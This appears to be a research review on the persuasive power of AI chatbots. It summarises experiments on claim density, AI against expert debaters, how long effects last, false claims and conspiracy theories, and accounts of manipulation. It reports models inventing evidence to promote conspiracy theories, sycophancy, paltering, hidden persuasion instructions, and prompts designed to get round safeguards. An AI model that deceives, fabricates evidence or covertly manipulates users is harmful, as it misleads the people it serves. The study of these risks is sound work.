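The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or by 27%. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. These methods may still work when people use them, because models may be bad at them or people may not believe that a machine is really listening.

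Some evidence suggests that rapport makes chatbots more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity. However, *Sensed but Not Told* describes more recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations.

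A chatbot can change people's opinions without being told to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied the views of 616 people in Britain on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group recorded their own views. The model had instructions to hold one of the two positions or no position, but not to persuade anyone. On a scale from 0 to 10, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model held that view and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it held the opposite one. They also moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position.

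The researchers found sycophancy in at least 87% of the conversations in every group. It was not associated with any change of opinion, but people whose conversations contained it enjoyed them more, felt that the AI agreed with them more and rated the AI as more persuasive. This suggests that people can't easily tell which parts of a conversation have changed their minds. The comparison is weak, though, because very few conversations lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign it at random.

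### Claim density

Because the instruction to use facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims that the persuader made in each conversation. This number is called claim density. It includes claims like "Rail fares have risen by 5% this year" but not opinions like "Fares are a disgrace." They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

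Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce larger changes of opinion, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points of further change. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in opinion change between all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

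The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring in one chatbot. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at first. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, four times the average, though more of them would be false.

However, the number of claims was not randomly assigned. An instruction to use facts may also make a model more relevant, more serious or more long-winded, so it is useful to see what happens when researchers remove the facts.

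#### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why talking to a chatbot changes people's belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,193 people in their analysis each described a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it. Most then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature at a time to see which changes would weaken the effect.

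Telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change tested that substantially weakened the conversation's effect on people's opinions. The effect persisted when researchers presented the conversation as a debate, told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, or replaced the conversation with a single message that addressed the person's own reasons. These results make it less likely that people changed their minds because the model was friendly or the exchange was long.

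Cutting the length of the chatbot's replies roughly in half did not clearly weaken the effect. This result fits less well with claim density as an explanation, because shorter replies usually have room for fewer claims. The experiment was large enough to detect a halving of the effect but could have missed a smaller reduction. A few claims may also be enough when they directly address why someone believes something.

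### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a candidate might be harder to change than opinions about a policy, because people often see a party as part of who they are. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in Nature in December 2025. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), people exchanged three rounds of messages with it. The model had instructions to be respectful and use facts, and it had information on which candidate the person preferred.

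More than 2,300 Americans took part in an experiment about two months before their presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him, although a co-author puts that shift at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier American elections.

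Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved voters about 10 points toward a candidate they had opposed. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot had little to add. This would fit with earlier research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, showing that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about. The largest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed an even less familiar subject, a local vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs.

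Lin's team also tested chatbots that could not use facts. According to Science in Poland, this reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, so facts matter in elections too.

These results show that people don't simply reject evidence that conflicts with what they already believe, Ethan Porter of George Washington University told Scientific American. Some political scientists doubt that facts can change political opinions, because people tend to dismiss whatever doesn't suit their side. The results count against the strongest version of that view.

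### Contests with human experts

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, chatbots should have an advantage over people, who can't recall and type dozens of facts in a few minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, and later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI was one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was instructed to provide information. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

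The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents and motivate them. They recruited 132 ordinary online workers, then held a separate four-round tournament with 1,154 people and kept 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy questions and were paid for about eight hours of research. Finally, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

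| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over each group was far too large to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. No individual layperson, tournament winner or debater had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

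#### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have improved by studying computers that can beat them, so the researchers let the debaters study the AI in a similar way. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

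After this, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect on opinions rose by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

### Slowing the AI down

The unrestricted AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers had another version of it write short replies and wait before sending them.

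The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models did not follow instructions about length very precisely. The researchers therefore set a new target every day. If p is the share of the conversations already collected, the target was:

new target = (goal − p × average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

For example, if the goal is an average of 51 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

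| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |

(The debaters' gap before coaching is 6.0 points here and 4.6 in the earlier table because this analysis compares them only with the AI in their own experiment.)

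The restrictions removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's conversations still had as many exchanges, but the average number of factual claims in them fell from about 37 to 12.

People's ratings of the conversations also suggest that the information was important. When the AI was slow and brief, people rated it about 12 points lower on both making strong arguments and teaching them something, but only 6 or 7 points lower on being enjoyable and making them feel understood.

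The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer significantly more persuasive than people. Claim density can therefore explain why some people are more persuasive than others, as well as why the AI was more persuasive than any of them.

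#### What claim density leaves unexplained

The experiment changed the speed and length of the AI's replies at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A delay of a minute and a half gives people time to think of counterarguments and also makes a conversation more tedious.

The numbers themselves suggest that something besides claim density was involved. The coached debaters' 54% increase was an increase of about 1.6 claims, which means that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Suppose that the effect depends on the proportional change in claims, and that the cut from 37 to 12 caused the AI's entire loss of 4.2 points. The cut from 12 to 4.6 should then have cost:

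4.2 × ln(12 ÷ 4.6) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The debaters should have been 3.6 points behind the slowed AI, but they tied with it. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or the AI's slowness and brevity reduced its effect in some way other than by limiting the number of claims it made.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little. People may also see a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each claim. Or most claims may have no effect on a particular person, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of persuading that person, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of 12 claims did, and an 85% chance with 37 claims.

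Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Other research is of limited help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most studies measure only whether opinions changed, not what people were thinking.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from the chatbot. About half barely changed their opinions, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. This fits better with one or two arguments convincing people than with every claim having a steady effect. But the pattern comes from only 84 conversations, and the statistical method sorts people into separate groups even if the real differences between them are gradual.

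#### Knowing what the chatbot is for

The same information can also persuade people less when they know why they are getting it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) repeated the design of the Science paper with a newer model, 1,500 British adults and 60 issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference, probably because almost everyone already knew. But when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

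By contrast, when Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, the warning did not clearly weaken the effect. People may object less to open persuasion than to a chatbot told to hide it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also claimed to represent a political campaign, which may have made people more suspicious. Either way, the number of claims can't fully explain the effect, since that chatbot had the same instructions whether or not people could see them.

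### From opinions to donations

A conversation that changes someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a paper by several of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of models and conversation types. The combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got people to act. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting them to sign a petition.

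In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the AI's instructions, telling it to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The difference between the AI and canvasser groups was 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI got more people to give, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

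This shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond ratings on a scale, but it doesn't show that claim density was the reason. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven possible causes, from emotion to helping them plan what to do, perhaps because people who feel convinced rate everything more highly. The researchers had also just given participants the £1, so the result may not apply to a large or monthly donation of their own money.

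### How long the change lasts

Part of the effect disappears within weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the election study.

The 2026 study followed people for longer. In September, 2,782 of the participants in its policy experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations.

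| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect five to ten months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people did with a new £1 bonus.

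Opinions seem to move back toward their starting point quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% of it (0.4¹⁰) would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned the follow-up when they registered the study, and the interval for the AI's effect comes close to zero. Even so, a change that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers had also wondered whether the AI's long, rapid replies, which left people less time to think critically, would make its effect fade faster, but the effect did not fade faster.

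For a political campaign, a conversation the day before an election could therefore have several times the effect of one the previous spring. No one yet knows whether regular conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

### Text, strangers and paid attention

Most of this evidence comes from typed conversations, where a model has the advantage of being able to write 294 words in an instant. Speaking would force it to slow down, and people may be more persuasive when others can hear or see them. Frantzi and colleagues found that spoken conversations with AI can also change opinions, and Moore and colleagues got a similar result with 24 people. But neither study randomly assigned people to speech or text, so we don't know how much persuasiveness a model loses by slowing to a speaking pace.

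The human experts also had some disadvantages they would not have at work, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers and were talking to strangers. A doctor or a friend might be much more persuasive than a debater because people already trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may also do better.

The participants were paid volunteers, and those in the 2026 policy experiments spent a median of 14 minutes on the conversation. Few people would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention at home. Participants in the election study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an everyday assistant slipped in arguments about a basic income, which had about a tenth of the effect of a single conversation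 devoted to the subject.

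## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Chatbots tend to change people's opinions more when they make more factual claims. That count includes false claims, so a chatbot might persuade people just as well by making things up.

Suppose a chatbot argues that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. It says that a similar charge elsewhere cut traffic by 40%, when the real figure was 15%. As with the travel assistant's message about the last two rooms, this is deception if the operator knowingly supplied the false figure, but not if the model produced it by mistake.

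The operator may also have asked only for the most persuasive case, and the model may have made more false claims as a result. This isn't deception at first, because nobody intended the falsehoods. But if the operator learns that a claim is false and keeps using it because it works, they are then deceiving people.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true claims are than arguments for false ones. If a chatbot moves people 12 points toward a true claim and 9 points toward a false one, the truth advantage is 3 points.

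In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect true claims to persuade better than false ones, and reasons to doubt it. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and research suggests that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If so, easily produced AI arguments could be good for public debate, because the side with better evidence would win more often.

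People can't easily check a statistic mid-conversation, so an invented one may work as well as a real one. A dishonest persuader may even do better than an honest one, because they aren't limited to real evidence and can invent whatever would be most convincing.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Research on this question began with a more hopeful result, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists thought that such beliefs met needs, such as certainty or feeling unique, so evidence would do little to change them. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard correction may address neither.

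Participants described their theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this explanation and argued against it for three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

People who discussed their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief in both experiments. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the comparison group's in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of them ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group.

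The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. Even if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Political persuasion fades much faster. In one large study, only about 40% of the effect remained after a month. This may be because people rarely hear new arguments for an unusual theory but hear about taxes or immigration all the time. The studies differ in so many ways, though, that this is only a guess.

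Later experiments found similar effects on beliefs closely tied to politics and identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. A chatbot that addressed their specific claims lowered their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong did. Those who had been most confident changed the most, though their confidence also had more room to fall. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that short conversations with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

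All these chatbots argued against the conspiracy theories. To find out whether being right had made them more persuasive, researchers also needed chatbots that argued for the theories.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those with ratings between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Comparing committed believers with committed skeptics would have been less fair because the two groups differ in many other ways.

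The theories included claims about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the idea that the Moon landing was a hoax. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of them false and 2% true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The instructions in both allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to argue accurately.

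| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

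In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The confidence intervals are consistent with an advantage for true claims of up to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second, so a large advantage is unlikely. The safeguards made little difference. When told to argue for the theory, the standard model tried to do so in 97% of conversations.

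The first version of the paper claimed more strongly that AI promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it refuted them. The latest version says only that the researchers "did not find consistent evidence of a truth advantage", partly because newer models gave more varied results.

The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The truth may have an advantage in producing large changes, but the scale may explain part of the difference. Only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only people who start at 40 or above can fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall.

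#### People preferred the misleading chatbot

In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory (3.84). They also felt that the misleading chatbot was more collaborative and told them more that was new to them. Their trust in AI rose after both conversations, but slightly more after the misleading one. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

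One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found at least partly believable. The misleading chatbot supported that judgment, while the other chatbot challenged it. False stories may also seem more informative because they are more surprising.

Ratings were similar in the second experiment. Across all four experiments combined, however, people rated the chatbot that argued against the theory more highly. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with its main conclusion, so the preference for misleading chatbots may not apply to every model.

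#### Reversing the effect

After the final questions, the researchers told people in the misleading group that the AI might have used false information. A new chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started.

One person was initially 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a correction. Most people's confidence changed far less but followed the same pattern.

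A new false belief therefore seems easy to correct when the correction comes immediately and addresses every claim. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot would rarely get such a correction, and the researchers didn't test whether a correction made months later would work as well.

#### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, but did not significantly change its ability to argue against them.

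The instruction had two effects. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't do so. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but was less persuasive. The average change in those conversations was about:

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

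Without the accuracy instruction, the standard model raised belief by 11.9 points. Less persuasive arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the failure to argue for the theory accounts for about 3. The paper attributes most of the loss to the failure to argue, but judging by its own numbers, having to use true claims seems to have mattered at least as much.

This comparison is between separate experiments, and participants in the third were about ten years younger on average. However, the model lowered belief by similar amounts in all three, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the result.

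The model also became more accurate when told to, so it must have had some information about which claims were likely to be true.

#### Misleading people with true facts

Even with the accuracy instruction, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, and only 5.9% of the claims it used to support the theories were false. A persuader can mislead people by stating some true facts and leaving out others, a tactic researchers call paltering. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that governments seed clouds to make rain and that the US Army secretly sprayed particles over American cities during the Cold War. If it didn't also explain that aircraft trails are mostly ice crystals, someone might conclude that the trails are part of a secret program.

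This is still deception if the operator knows the conclusion is false. It is hard to catch, because a fact-checker who looks at each sentence separately will find nothing wrong. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

### Whether newer models will argue for a falsehood

The fourth experiment compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers gave them permission to invent evidence but left the developers' safeguards in place. The results for the conversations in which each model was supposed to promote the theory were:

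| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people who talked to it believed the conspiracy theory less afterward, even though the model had been instructed to promote it. This suggests that developers can prevent a capable model from promoting falsehoods, though the other three had not done so. Newer models may behave differently.

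Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points respectively when they argued against the theories. Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories, while Gemini was better at refuting them.

Claude also raised belief the most, even though a far smaller share of its claims were false than of Grok's or Gemini's. The models differ in many other ways, but this result suggests that inventing more evidence doesn't always make a chatbot more persuasive.

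An instruction to be accurate won't stop an operator who wants to deceive people, because the operator can leave it out. The developer's training is a stronger safeguard because it still applies when the operator asks for falsehoods. But it offers no protection against an operator who uses a different company's model.

#### What people were willing to post

The fourth experiment also tested whether a change in belief would affect what people told others. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. For ethical reasons, participants did not publish the posts.

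After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After a chatbot promoted the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

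So Claude could raise private belief by 23 points without clearly making people more willing to spread the theory. People may worry that sharing something that turns out to be false would hurt their reputation. That worry would also explain why people whose chatbot argued against the theory became less willing to promote it even when their own belief hadn't fallen.

If people behave this way on real social media, false beliefs from chatbots may spread less than the changes in private belief suggest. But people also act on beliefs they never post about, for example when they vote or decide whether to get vaccinated.

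### When persuasion makes a chatbot less accurate

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told models to promote claims that were mostly false. In the 2025 experiments on political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues, the aim was only to persuade. The team checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web, after confirming on a smaller set that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

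Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate. However, the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | Higher | 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions |
| Using that version instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points higher | About 12.5 percentage points lower |
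| Choosing the replies a scoring model rated as most persuasive (Llama models) | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 percentage points lower |

Asking for facts made GPT-4o less accurate, possibly because a model asked for many facts runs out of well-known ones and starts making claims that only sound right.

The person may still hear more true claims when the model is told to use facts, along with more false ones. At the accuracy rates in the table, the 25 or so claims that GPT-4o made under that instruction would include about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims under other instructions would include about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones.

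The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, rather than something that helps persuade people. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account.

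This fits with the conspiracy results. Most political issues have facts supporting both sides, so a persuader can usually find enough evidence without lying. A false conspiracy theory has less true evidence behind it, which may be why GPT-4o became so much less effective at promoting such theories when it had to be accurate.

#### People rarely notice false claims

In the 2026 contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were almost completely unable to tell when a chatbot was making things up, an ability that would reduce the harm done by its false claims. After each conversation, participants rated whether the other side had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccuracy therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation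 in people's suspicions (the square of the correlation).

People's sense of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Unlike the finding about the accuracy instruction, these are only correlations, but they suggest that people respond to what looks like information whether or not it is true.

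People may still learn to recognize an unreliable source if they get repeated advice from it and see how that advice turns out, but a single conversation about government policy gives them no such feedback.

### When chatbots leave people better informed

Most people use a chatbot to find something out, and most operators haven't told it to promote a falsehood. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested what people learn in this situation. They ran a series of randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain, according to the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team works.

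Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Their knowledge of those two subjects improved by almost exactly the same amount whichever tool they used.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

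These results are consistent with the experiments on persuasion, because the same model can inform people when they ask it a question and mislead them when an operator tells it to. But they are evidence against the idea that chatbots usually make people less informed, at least on familiar subjects with plenty of reliable sources.

### How often chatbots repeat false news

Models are more likely to make unintended errors about recent news, when few reliable articles exist and false ones may be spreading quickly. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than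 28% in January 2026.

The rise in 2025 occurred partly because chatbots had begun answering more questions instead of declining, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. They had also gained access to the web, which helps them answer questions about recent events but exposes them to false articles.

NewsGuard's rate combines the answers to three kinds of question, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. For each claim, the company asks one neutral question, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). If a chatbot repeated false claims in response to 10% of the first two kinds and 65% of the third, its overall rate would be about 28%, even though people who weren't trying to get around the safeguards would usually get a correct answer.

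A more recent test left out the malicious questions. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. For example, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" assumes that Ukraine did it, but Russia did. In July 2026, NewsGuard put the questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR tested four search engines.

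Chatbots in an NPR test correctly rejected false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The remaining answers were mixed. For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and only later added that it couldn't find official confirmation.

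A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. This happened in 18 of 120 searches (15%). The comparison with chatbots is rough because judging an answer is different from judging a page of links. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most people. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than either chatbots or ordinary links, though Google's did well. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

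Fact-checks seem to help chatbots get such questions right. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of those that none had covered. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

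## When influence becomes manipulation

A chatbot can mislead someone without stating anything false, for example by leaving out the ordinary explanation for aircraft trails. It can also pressure someone with the truth, as the travel assistant would have done by telling a recently divorced mother that her children deserved the better hotel. Many people would call both manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

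Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to consider, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about how to define manipulation, and the definition affects which chatbots count as manipulative.

### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

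The best argument for this account is that people can correct for influences they know about. A customer who knows that a salesman earns a commission can discount his enthusiasm. The argument fits chatbots well, because users rarely see the system prompt. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot's effect on opinions halved when people could read its instructions.

But some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in does it openly, and most people know when they are being guilt-tripped. Susser and colleagues reply that such manipulators are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation.

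### Influence that works around reason

On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This account explains why manipulation seems disrespectful, since the manipulator operates the person like a machine instead of reasoning with them. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such messages worked.

Read strictly, this account covers very little. It leaves out Susser and colleagues' example of someone who wants their partner to clean the house and falsely says that a parent is coming to visit, because the partner reasons well, but from a false belief. A looser version, which counts any influence other than rational argument, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job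 interview.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, such as that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters. This definition covers the lie about the visit and a guilt trip that makes someone feel guiltier than they should, but not the smoking warning, because fear is a fitting response to lung cancer.

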